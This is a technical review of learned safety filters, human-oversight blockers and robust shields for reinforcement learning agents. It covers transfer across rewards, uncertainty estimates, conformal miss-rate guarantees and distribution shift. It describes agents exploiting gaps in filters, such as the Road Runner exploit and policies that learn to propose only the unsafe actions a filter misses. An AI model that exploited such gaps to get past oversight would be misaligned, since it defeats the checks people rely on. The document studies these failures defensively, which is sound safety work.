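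Faster labelling could cut the 110 days only to about 14, because the researchers put the minimum at about 0.1 seconds per observation. An agent that learns faster may not reduce the work either, since it may soon stop attempting catastrophes and leave the person fewer examples to label. Some dangers also appear only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off ledges, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. A person would need at least a year to oversee them for that long.

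One remedy is to gather examples from an agent that seeks out catastrophes. This lowers ρ, but that agent may not discover the same dangers as one trying to score. The Road Runner exploit took 16 million frames to appear, and a person working at Pong's labelling speed would have needed about 148 days to watch them all.

Another option is to call the person back only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. The program that makes the call must then be as reliable as the blocker. Saunders and colleagues point out that it must have no false negatives, so for every new kind of catastrophe it must either block the action or make sure that a person is watching.

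### The case for a filter that ignores the task

New labels would be unnecessary if one filter worked for every reward. The optimality result by Oh and colleagues gives the conditions under which it would, at least in theory. Here a "safe" action is one that is certain to leave the agent in a recoverable state, whatever chance brings. The argument has six premises:

1. Every training episode starts in a recoverable state.
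2. The dynamics, the reward rule and the filter don't change over time, and the reward is bounded.
3. The filter always outputs a safe action.
4. The filter passes every safe action unchanged.
5. The learning algorithm gets as close as required to the best policy in the filtered environment.
6. The same filter stays in place after training.

Safety follows directly, because the agent starts in a recoverable state and every action it takes leads to another one. To see why the filter costs no reward, let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter outputs when the agent proposes a in state s. The highest long-run reward available in the filtered environment, V(s), satisfies

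V(s) = maximum over all proposals a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × average of V(s′)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on future reward. The filter outputs only safe actions, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. So the maximum over all proposals equals the maximum over all safe actions. That gives the equation for the best safe policy, which has only one solution, so the two values must be equal.

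The conditions on the filter don't involve the reward, so Oh and colleagues conclude that designers need to compute it only once for any number of tasks, provided the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

A learned filter with false positives breaks the fourth premise. The agent can then learn only the best policy the filter permits, and how much it loses depends on the reward. Suppose the filter in the lava grid wrongly blocks every move into the cell below the lava. If the goal is in the top right corner, the agent loses nothing, because several of the shortest routes avoid that cell. If a new reward puts the only prize in that cell, the agent can never collect it, however long it trains. The filter's mistake is the same in both tasks, so a designer can't judge from the old task alone how much a false positive matters.

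False negatives break the third premise. The learning algorithm still searches for the best policy in the filtered environment, but that policy may include a danger the filter misses. In Road Runner, the most rewarding behavior the agent discovered was one the filter should have blocked, and a better learning algorithm would be more likely to find it.

The experiments by Oh and colleagues don't test whether one learned filter can serve several rewards. A simulated car drives to a goal in one task and circles a track in the other. Its sensors supply 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, so a filter built for one could not run on the other without changes. For the filters that rely on a learned estimate, the researchers also chose the threshold in each task that gave the highest return and the fewest violations. The reward therefore influenced the threshold, although the theory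 treats the filter and the reward as separate.

The sixth premise also matters in practice. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that an agent trained behind a filter may depend on it and perform poorly without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a later study of competing robots, describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the task policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Replacing the filter, even with a more accurate one, changes the environment the agent learned in, so the agent may need further training.

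### A new agent behind a fixed filter

Zhang and colleagues tested part of this idea in two simulated environments. They trained a task policy and a filter together, froze the filter, then trained a new task policy from scratch with the filter in place. In the first environment, a point mass moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but earns the most reward 2 units from the centre. In the second, a car must circle a track without crossing a boundary.

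| Training | Point mass: return, safe episodes | Car: return, safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and filter together | −220.6, 100% | 19.2, 100% |
| New policy behind the frozen filter | −221.1, 99.98% | 18.5, 100% |
| Policy not trained through the filter | −230.5, 97.5% | 9.0, 98.4% |

The new policies did almost as well as the originals, which shows that the filter works with a new agent pursuing the same goal. The researchers call the filter transferable, but they don't report changing the reward in this test. The new agent had the same reasons to approach the boundary as the old one, and probably visited similar states.

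The point-mass filter learned a boundary close to the exact one in the states the agent visited, but a new reward could take the agent to states where the match is worse. A stronger test would freeze the filter, train agents on several rewards, and use copies of the simulator's state to count false alarms and missed dangers.

When the task policy didn't learn from the filter's corrections (last row of the table), the car's return was less than half as high. Safety also fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the training data and made it harder to learn a good filter.

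Another of their tests shows the danger of relying on one task policy for data. The system normally lets a separate safety-seeking policy control the agent some of the time, so the critic also learns from the states that policy visits. Without this extra data, the share of safe point-mass episodes fell to 83.9 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. If the average covers three training runs, as in their main experiments, two perfect runs and one at about 52 per cent would give these figures. A critic trained on narrow data may therefore look fine in most runs but fail badly in another, even when the reward stays the same.

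### Moving a safety critic to a new task

Srinivasan and colleagues trained a critic on an easier task, froze it, and used it to filter an agent learning a harder one. A four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. A robot hand first learned to turn a cube 90 degrees and then had to turn it 135 degrees.

The walking robot fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster gait. An agent with the same preparation but no safety critic fell about three times as often. In the cube task, the filtered agent dropped the cube least often of the methods tested, but performed worse than the agent without a critic. The researchers describe the filtered policy as overly cautious. False positives would explain this, since a critic trained on smaller turns may have overestimated the risk of larger ones, but they did not measure error rates.

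The critic's settings probably made the transfer easier. Discounting shrinks the scores of distant failures, so with the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, the filter ignores even a certain failure if it is seven or more steps away. This short horizon leaves little time for the old and new policies to diverge, but it also means the filter can miss dangers that develop slowly.

The safety proof by Srinivasan and colleagues handles a change of policy by assuming an environment in which any action that can cause failure on the next step does so with a probability above the threshold. A perfect critic can then catch the final dangerous action under any policy, as long as a safe alternative exists. But when movement is noisy, a step near a lava pit may carry a risk below the threshold, and a new policy may take many such steps.

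The theory behind the researchers' critic assumes that the filter stays on. But they computed the critic's training targets using later actions from the unfiltered policy, because the untrained critic otherwise rejected most safe actions. This ties the critic more closely to the old task policy's behaviour.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) reduced that dependence by updating the critic while the new agent learned. The critic estimates the risk of an action, assuming that the current task policy and a learned fallback controller continue to share control. Its training data change as the task policy changes.

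The researchers first trained the critic and the fallback controller on recordings that contained deliberate failures. In the navigation tasks, for example, a simple program steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. The recordings did not have to show anyone completing the task, and the researchers suggest that data from other tasks in the same environment could also work. Their experiments therefore test a large change of agent, from a program that deliberately causes collisions to one that pursues reward, but they don't compare different rewards.

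In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours, the system did much worse without this early training. Switching off the later updates hurt performance far less. The system evidently learned most of what it knew about danger in that task from the failure recordings, and this knowledge still applied once the agent began to pursue reward. The method also worked well with only 1,000 recorded steps instead of the usual 20,000.

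Thananjeyan and colleagues report that in most tasks the fallback controller was already active when a failure happened. In those cases, either the filter had raised the alarm too late or the fallback could not prevent the harm. Updating the critic might trigger the alarm earlier, but a poor fallback needs its own training.

An agent that learns with a filter must also connect each result with the action it proposed. If the filter replaces "right" with "up" and the training data record only "up", the agent never learns what happens when it proposes "right". Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the proposed action for this reason. They found that the agent rarely completed the block task without this step. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives the same rule for algorithms that learn only from their current policy's behaviour, but notes that other algorithms can treat the filter's replacement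 action as an expert's example.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tests transfer between two tasks, in which a simulated robot first learns to press buttons and then has to reach a goal. The method transfers learned safety information that helps the agent choose its actions, rather than a filter that blocks them. Even when the researchers froze this information, the agent learned the second task from less experience and met its safety limit sooner. When they kept updating the information during the second task, final performance was similar to learning it from scratch, and the agent again met the limit sooner. This is evidence that knowledge of danger can carry over between rewards, but it may not apply to filters, because an agent can learn to ignore misleading information but not a filter that wrongly blocks its actions.

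*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) argues that its filter generalises to any task policy because it is trained separately from the task policy, with its own reward and its own store of data. Separate training can remove the assumption that the agent will keep following the old policy, but it does not ensure that the stored data include the states the agent will reach under a new reward.

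## Uncertainty estimates and statistical guarantees on missed dangers

A learned filter gives every proposed action a risk score, even in states unlike its training data, where a low score may just reflect bad extrapolation. Engineers can estimate the filter's uncertainty and block actions when it is high. They can also set the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that guarantees a maximum miss rate under certain conditions, but both approaches can fail under distribution shift.

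### Risk, uncertainty and familiarity

An action's risk, the filter's uncertainty about that risk, and the familiarity of the input are separate. Suppose half of all moves from one cell slip into the lava, and the training data contain thousands of these moves. The risk is 0.5, the estimate is reliable, and the input is familiar. If the data contain only two such moves, one fatal and one harmless, the estimate is again 0.5, but a few more examples could change it to 0.1 or 0.9. A picture of the grid with a purple floor may be unfamiliar even though the filter's estimate is still correct.

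An ensemble, like the five CoinRun agents described earlier, measures uncertainty by how much its separately trained networks disagree. If four networks each predict a risk of 0.5, their average is 0.5 and their disagreement is zero. If two predict 0 and two predict 1, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement is as large as possible.

A Gaussian process predicts an outcome by comparing the new input with stored examples, and it attaches a variance to each prediction. With one stored example at distance d and negligible measurement noise, the variance as a share of its maximum is

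1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

where ℓ is the distance over which the model treats outcomes as related. The share is about 1 per cent at a tenth of ℓ and 98 per cent at twice ℓ. The variance therefore measures uncertainty and familiarity together.

A novelty detector flags an input when it estimates that similar inputs were rare in the training data, whether or not the input is dangerous.

All three can be confidently wrong:

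- **Ensemble.** Nine blockers train on grids where the lava is always in an inner cell, and all nine learn that moves onto the outer ring are safe. When the lava moves to the outer ring, they agree that the fatal moves are harmless.
- **Gaussian process.** A model has stored many stops by a car with new brakes, and correctly predicts that the car needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. The brakes wear and the car now needs 8 metres. The variance stays small, because with fixed settings it depends on the distances between inputs and not on the measured outcomes.
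- **Novelty detector.** The lava moves one cell, but the filter receives only the agent's coordinates and proposed move. Every input is familiar, so the detector flags nothing.

*When World Models Lie* uses a simulated car to demonstrate the problem for ensembles. The researchers trained a world model (a network that predicts how the scene will develop) on 1,500 recordings, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low throughout the zone, and a filter that relied on this disagreement let the car hit an obstacle.

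Novelty detectors can also fail when the world model predicts a familiar outcome for an unfamiliar situation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model trained without any examples of a car entering a certain dangerous region. When asked to predict such an entry, the model placed the car in a safe spot elsewhere. In a related test, a filter missed 44 per cent of unsafe states when its novelty detector examined only the predicted state, and 13 per cent when the detector examined the state and action together. The paper counts "safe" as positive, so these miss rates are one minus its true-negative rates.

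### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Seo and colleagues built a filter that treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. An ensemble predicts the next state in the world model's internal representation. They measure disagreement within the ensemble by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual predictions from the uncertainty of the pooled prediction. Ordinary randomness raises both terms, so it largely cancels out. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the transition counts as a failure in training, as a collision or a toppled block would. The safety critic and the fallback controller learn to avoid states that lead to either kind of failure, so the filter can intervene before the robot reaches unfamiliar states.

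The uncertainty threshold is set on held-out recordings of familiar behaviour. This limits how often the filter mistakes familiar behaviour for unfamiliar behaviour, but not how often it misses dangers, because the recordings contain no unfamiliar behaviour.

They tested the threshold on a simulated car that had to stay within a corridor. The training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives, so every unsafe state was unfamiliar. They compared the filter's classification of each state with an exact solution. The table again converts their figures.

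| Uncertainty threshold | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 4% | 15% |
| Calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 57% | 2% |

The calibrated threshold worked well in this experiment, but the setup favoured the method because every dangerous state was also unfamiliar. In a new building, most unfamiliar states would be safe.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The training data contained both successes and failures. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

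| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding ensemble disagreement prevented 10 failures per 100 runs but caused 7 more timeouts. The simpler measure, which Seo and colleagues say also responds to ordinary randomness, prevented 2 more failures than ensemble disagreement but caused 20 more timeouts. It is the better choice only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as a timeout.

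The researchers also ran tests with a real robot arm playing Jenga. They trained on 720 recordings, including 90 failures, and replayed the actions from 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the filter for known failures. The researchers caution that the model's predictions can be wrong even for familiar states, and that their statistical guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar transitions rather than the safety of the whole system.

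In a new environment, this approach may block everything. For example, if the lighting in a new building makes every camera image unfamiliar, the filter may block every action the robot proposes. It would then miss no danger, but if one proposal in 166 is unsafe, it would raise 165 false alarms for every justified block. The robot would also gather little experience that could show the building is safe.

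The fallback may also be unsafe in unfamiliar states, because it may have learned from the same earlier data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes how a more cautious switching threshold can make a learned fallback take over in states outside its training data, where it may behave unpredictably and sometimes cause harm.

### The Gaussian-process recovery shield

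A fallback controller that engineers have checked in advance avoids this problem in the states their check covers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines such a controller with a learned model of the dynamics. The designer supplies the controller and a "home" region in which it can keep the system indefinitely.

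When the task policy proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action and then switched to the fallback. For each future step, it calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe limits and the system ends in the home region. Otherwise, the fallback acts. Where data are scarce, the ellipsoids are larger, so the shield blocks more actions.

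The permitted risks add up over an episode, so a shield that allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step allows a total risk of up to 10 per cent over 1,000 steps. A shield that checked the per-step risk by random simulation would need about 46,000 simulated futures for 99 per cent confidence, according to a formula that Goodall and Belardinelli cite. The ellipsoids take a single calculation, but they are valid only if the Gaussian process has realistic error bars and its predictions are close to normally distributed. The researchers tested for normality and found the deviations mostly negligible. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the predictions failed the test at every step from the twelfth onwards, although with 5,000 samples per step even small deviations can cause a failure.

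By the end of training, the shield was preventing all violations in ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. Violations occurred early in training, before the model was accurate. A change in the dynamics after training could make the model inaccurate again and lead to more violations, and the small variances left over from the old data would not reveal the error. The experiments don't include such a change.

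The shield's caution also reduced reward in some tasks. In one, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart while moving at a target speed. It earned 31 points on average with the shield, while an agent trained with a constraint on expected harm earned 152 but stayed safe only 98 per cent of the time. In another task, a hopping robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the fallback controller and the size of its home region.

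### Conformal calibration step by step

Conformal calibration makes no assumption about how the filter works. It uses a calibration set of unsafe examples that played no part in training, and it works in four steps:

1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, ε.
2. Collect n unsafe examples and sort their risk scores from lowest to highest.
3. Let k be the whole part of ε × (n + 1).
4. Take the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every action that scores at or above it.

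With 19 examples and ε at 10 per cent, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. If there are no ties, the score of a new unsafe example from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses the example only if its score takes one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10 per cent.

If ε × (n + 1) is below 1, k is zero and no calibration score is low enough to serve as the threshold, so the filter has to block everything to keep the guarantee. The smallest miss rate that n examples can guarantee without blocking everything is 1/(n + 1). For the 120 catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates, that is 1/121, or about 0.8 per cent. The threshold is then the lowest of the 120 scores, so a single safe action mislabelled as unsafe could lower it a lot and cause many false alarms.

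When unsafe examples are scarce, splitting them between classification and calibration weakens the guarantee on missed dangers. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system for a quadcopter that uses the same 25 unsafe recordings for both. The system can guarantee a miss rate of at most 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. A comparison method that set aside ten of the recordings for calibration could guarantee only 1/11, or 9.1 per cent.

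Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tested a slightly different version of the rule on recorded traffic. Their system warns a driver when a program predicts that another vehicle will come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of the target, and the false-positive rate was well below 1 per cent.

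### What the guarantee leaves out

The miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Suppose 100 teams each collect 99 unsafe examples and use the lowest score as their threshold. The teams' average miss rate is 1 per cent, but about 37 of the 100 filters miss more than that. Conformal calibration seems to need far fewer than the 299 examples mentioned earlier because it caps only this average at 1 per cent. If each team collected 299 examples instead, only about 5 of the 100 filters would exceed the cap.

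The guarantee is also an average over dangers, so the miss rate for one kind of hazard can be high even when the guarantee holds, as in the maze experiment. Misses may cluster too. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet.

False positives have no limit, as Luo and colleagues showed with a program that predicts whether a robot will fail to pick up an object.

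| Risk score | Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's prediction | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Program's prediction | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Random numbers | Range of targets | Within the guaranteed limit | 90–95% |

The guarantee holds even if the filter's scores are random, because the rule only compares how unsafe examples rank against each other. A filter with random scores has to block about 95 per cent of all examples to catch 95 per cent of the unsafe ones.

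Luo and colleagues also proved that guaranteeing a very low rate of missed dangers from few unsafe examples forces a high false-positive rate. For any rule that uses only the ranking of the scores, the false-positive rate must be at least 1 − (n + 1) × ε, where n is the number of unsafe examples and ε is the cap on the rate of missed dangers. With 120 unsafe examples and a cap of 0.1 per cent, the filter would have to block at least 87.9 per cent of safe actions.

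Catching a dangerous action prevents harm only if the fallback works. Mootz and colleagues prove that, with the filter in place, the system leaves the recoverable states with probability at most ε on each step if the fallback always keeps a recoverable system recoverable.

### How a shift breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the old and new unsafe examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined list is equally likely. Examples drawn independently from one unchanging source meet this condition.

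The guarantee can fail when the layout changes. Suppose a filter has learned to treat moves onto the outer ring as safe, and all 120 of its calibration examples have the lava in an inner cell. Every example scores above 0.9, so the threshold is also above 0.9. After the lava moves to the outer ring, the fatal moves score close to zero, and the filter misses 100 per cent of them instead of the guaranteed maximum of 5 per cent.

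A learning agent can break the guarantee without any change to the grid. Suppose 4 per cent of the calibration examples are of one kind that scores low. The filter misses that kind, catches the rest and stays under the 5 per cent cap. If the missed kind earns reward, as the well-timed deaths in Road Runner did, the agent may learn to propose only that kind of unsafe action. The miss rate then rises to 100 per cent, even though no score or label has changed. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) makes the general point that every policy update violates exchangeability.

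Even a new threshold can cause a shift, since the filter's blocks affect which states the agent reaches.

A change in the base rate alone does not invalidate a cap on the miss rate. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by deleting safe examples from their calibration data, which barely changed the results.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can correct the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each example in proportion to how much more likely its input is under the new conditions than the old.

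Suppose 100 of the 120 unsafe examples come from the centre of a map and 20 from the edge, but half of all future dangers will be at the edge. Each edge example gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ (20/120) = 3, and each centre example gets 0.5 ÷ (100/120) = 0.6. Suppose also that the filter is worse at the edge, so edge examples have the lowest scores. With ε at 5 per cent, the ordinary rule sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score, which would miss about 14 per cent of future dangers. The weighted rule adds the weights of the examples below the threshold to the weight of the new example, and keeps the sum at or below 5 per cent of the total weight. This sets the threshold at the second-lowest score, which reduces the miss rate to just under 5 per cent.

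After the correction, the threshold effectively depends on fewer examples. A common estimate of the effective sample size, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) discusses, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 120 examples here, it is about 67. The reduction can be much larger when some inputs are far more likely in use than in calibration, and *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which they are about 21 times as likely. Under a guarantee that scales with this largest ratio, 120 calibration examples would count as fewer than six.

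Engineers rarely know the ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled data collected under the new conditions. For a learning agent, the estimate goes out of date as the policy changes. *KMM-CP* (2026) also states that the calibration data must cover every region where new inputs can fall, and that the correct label for each input must stay the same. Weighting can't help when lava appears on an outer ring that never contained any, because there are no examples to weight. Weighting also fails for the filter that receives only coordinates, because moving the lava changes the correct labels.

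### Adding a safety margin

Engineers who know only the size of the shift can tighten the threshold to allow for it. If the old and new distributions of unsafe scores differ by at most 0.03 in total variation, the miss rate can rise by at most three percentage points. Calibrating for a miss rate of 2 per cent therefore keeps the new rate at or below 5 per cent. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes this approach for a broader family of distance measures.

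*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* applies it to a changing agent. After each policy update, the planner enlarges the safety distance around its predictions in proportion to how much the policy changed. This requires a known limit on how much a policy change can affect the prediction error. The method suits small, controlled updates better than an agent that discovers a new exploit.

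### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced, needs no advance knowledge of the shift. It replaces the fixed target with a working target that changes after each result:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here α is the desired long-run error rate, α(t) is the working target at time t, and γ is a step size. The term err(t) is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. An error makes the method more cautious, and each correct result relaxes it slightly.

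Suppose a filter could apply this rule to every unsafe proposal, with 120 calibration examples and both α and γ at 0.05. After the first miss, the working target falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, which is below 1/121, so the filter has to block everything. After three more unsafe proposals, the target reaches 0.01 and the filter starts to pass actions again.

If the lava has moved so that every fatal move scores below all 120 calibration examples, the filter misses the next fatal move, and the working target falls to −0.0375. The filter then blocks everything until it has blocked 19 more unsafe proposals, misses the next one, and repeats the cycle. It meets the promised miss rate of one in 20, but only by alternating between blocking everything and letting a fatal move through.

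The mathematical guarantee allows this. After T results, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (T × γ)

which is 20/T in the example. The bound says nothing useful about the first 20 unsafe proposals. After 1,000, it puts the average miss rate between 3 and 7 per cent. If one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe, that takes 100 million proposals. A long-run average is little comfort when a single miss can destroy the robot.

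A real filter also can't observe the errors that the formula requires, because a blocked action has no outcome to observe. Published filters therefore track a different error that they can measure at every step.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter using errors in the safety critic's own predictions. It proves that the average rate of these errors approaches the chosen limit, and notes that early tasks in effect calibrate the filter for later ones. *When World Models Lie* objects that a critic that learned from a wrong world model can make predictions that are consistent with each other but wrong about reality.

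*When World Models Lie* instead compares each predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image. Recent errors determine the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter judges the action by the most dangerous state it can find in that region. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, so the filter intervened early and steered clear of the obstacle. However, the filter needs some distance to react, and the car could hit an obstacle right at the edge of the zone before the filter had measured any error.

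The paper's guarantee bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the filter misses a danger. The method caps the radius using earlier recordings to prevent excessive caution, and the proof assumes that new drives are exchangeable with those recordings. A slippery zone absent from the recordings can violate this assumption, so the successful intervention there is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

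### Collecting a new calibration set

Luo and colleagues suggest collecting fresh examples after a shift, since about 50 unsafe ones were enough in most of their experiments. At the labelling speed in Pong, finding 50 unsafe examples would take a person just under two hours if one proposal in 166 is unsafe, and about 46 days if one in 100,000 is.

The new threshold restores the guarantee as long as conditions then stay the same, but it doesn't improve how the filter ranks actions. The coordinate-only filter can't distinguish the new fatal moves from harmless ones, so it would meet the guaranteed miss rate by blocking nearly every move.

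## Filters designed in advance for unseen environments

Relabelling after every change is slow, and the filter can miss dangers in the meantime. Designers can instead prepare the filter before deployment. They can train it on many environments, compute it for the worst dynamics they consider possible, base its decisions on what the agent's sensors detect nearby, or make it check at every step that a fallback manoeuvre would still work.

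### Varied training environments

Training in varied environments prepares a filter for changes within the range of that variation. It works best when the filter's input shows which environment the agent is in, as a picture of the lava grid does; otherwise, the filter learns an average across those environments.

Training a blocker on varied environments can increase either false positives or false negatives, depending on the mix. The car travelling at 4 metres per second needs 4 metres to stop with new brakes or 8 metres with worn ones. Designers might train a blocker on equal numbers of both cars but give it only distance and speed. At 5 metres from the wall, holding speed is safe in half the training examples and unsafe in the other half, so the blocker learns a risk of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, it stops every car at that distance, which is a false positive for the cars with new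 brakes. If only one training car in 2,000 has worn brakes, the learned risk is 0.0005, so the blocker lets every car continue, which is a false negative for those with worn brakes.

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to give a guarantee for new environments in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*. They trained one policy to do the task and a second to keep the robot safe, which took over when the first proposed something dangerous. The robot learned in simulation, then in a more specific "lab" setting with this filter on, and finally moved through real indoor spaces using a camera. For the last step, the researchers computed lower limits on expected performance and safety in unseen environments.

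They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a random mix of policies. A common form of it is

true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √((D + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2n))

where n is the number of training environments, D measures how far training moved the mix from its starting point, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With invented values of 1,000 environments, D = 10 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 9.7 percentage points. A system that failed in 5 per cent of training environments would then fail in at most 14.7 per cent of new ones. With 10,000 environments and the same D, the limit would be 8.2 per cent.

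Bounds of this kind assume that the training environments and the new ones are drawn independently from the same distribution, so a bound computed for flats does not apply to a warehouse. The bound is also on the average failure rate across environments, so the robot could fail every time in one rare kind of flat. It limits the failures of the whole system but does not limit how many safe actions the filter blocks.

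### Worst-case models

A shield can avoid the averaging problem if its designers build it for the most harmful dynamics they consider possible. They give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate, and the shield evaluates every action under the worst combination within those ranges.

Suppose an agent in a slippery grid with lava proposes a move that has three possible outcomes. The agent may land in a cell with no further risk, in a cell beside the lava where its risk of dying later is 20 per cent, or in the lava itself.

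| Outcome | Risk from there | Range of probability | Best estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe cell | 0% | 80–95% | 88% | 80% |
| Cell beside the lava | 20% | 4–15% | 9% | 15% |
| Lava | 100% | 1–5% | 3% | 5% |

To find the worst case, the shield assigns the lava as much probability as its range allows, then does the same for the cell beside the lava, and assigns the rest to the safe cell. The worst-case risk is 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 8 per cent, while the best estimates give 0.03 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 4.8 per cent. If the designers accept a risk of up to 5 per cent, a shield that uses the best estimates allows the move, but a worst-case shield blocks it.

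Which shield is right depends on the true probabilities. If these are 2 per cent for the lava and 6 per cent for the cell beside it, the true risk is 3.2 per cent and the worst-case shield has raised a false alarm. If they are 4.5 and 12 per cent, the true risk is 6.9 per cent and the other shield has missed a danger. As long as the ranges contain the true probabilities, the only mistake a worst-case shield can make is a false alarm.

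The ranges can come from data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. They count how often each action led to each next state and add a margin on both sides of the estimate:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

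Here N is the number of times the recordings contain that action in that state, and δ is the allowed chance that the range misses the true probability. The shield then works backwards from the unsafe states and the target states. For each action, it computes the worst-case probability of failing to reach a target safely, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If every range contains the true probability, every action the shield allows meets the designers' limit in the real environment.

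The margins can be very wide. Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, is a slippery eight-by-eight grid with holes. If each of its 256 state-action pairs has three possible outcomes, there are 768 ranges. For us to be 90 per cent sure that all of them hold, each can have only about a 1 in 7,700 chance of being wrong. After 100 recorded examples of an action in a state, the margin is about 22 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 12,000 examples. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods may give tighter ranges.

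With ranges that wide, some states may have no action that meets the limit. The method then allows the action closest to the limit and any others of similar risk. This lets the agent continue, but the guarantee assumes that every state has an action that meets the limit. The limit also applies to each state separately, so it does not cap the total risk of an episode.

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times in four small environments. With few recordings, the shielded methods earned more reward than the same methods without a shield. In a simplified Pacman game, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. In Frozen Lake, the shielded agents almost never got the negative scores that come from falling into holes, but with few recordings they also failed to reach the goal. False alarms could explain this failure, but the agents may also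 have had too little data to find the route.

More data can make a shielded agent perform worse. It narrows the ranges, so the shield allows more actions, and a poor policy may take them. Galesloot and colleagues found that in some environments, the policies that had produced the recordings scored lower behind a shield built from more data.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared worst-case shields with shields that trust the best estimates. They sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times. With small and moderate samples, the best-estimate shields often failed to keep the agent as safe as required, although the agent often earned high rewards. The worst-case shields met the requirement at every sample size at which the researchers could build them, but the agent earned less reward when samples were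 small. In a slippery version of Pacman, the ranges were at first too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and an agent that breaks the rules in 10 per cent of episodes would complete 15 without a violation about one time in five.

Their shield does cap the total risk, and it also solves the two-room problem described earlier, in which a shield with a 50 per cent limit had to either interfere with a harmless agent or fail to stop a reckless one. Before the coin toss, the agent has to announce how much risk it will take in each room, and the average can't exceed the limit. An agent that plans to take the fatal action only in the left room announces 100 per cent for the left and zero for the right, and the shield can let it act as planned. An agent that wants to take the fatal action in both rooms would have to announce 100 per cent for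 each, which exceeds the limit.

Neither method can learn from data alone that something is impossible. If an agent has never slipped in 100 attempts, its chance of slipping could still be 3 per cent. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designers know which transitions can occur. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested a version that replaces this assumption with another, that every possible transition has at least a certain minimum probability.

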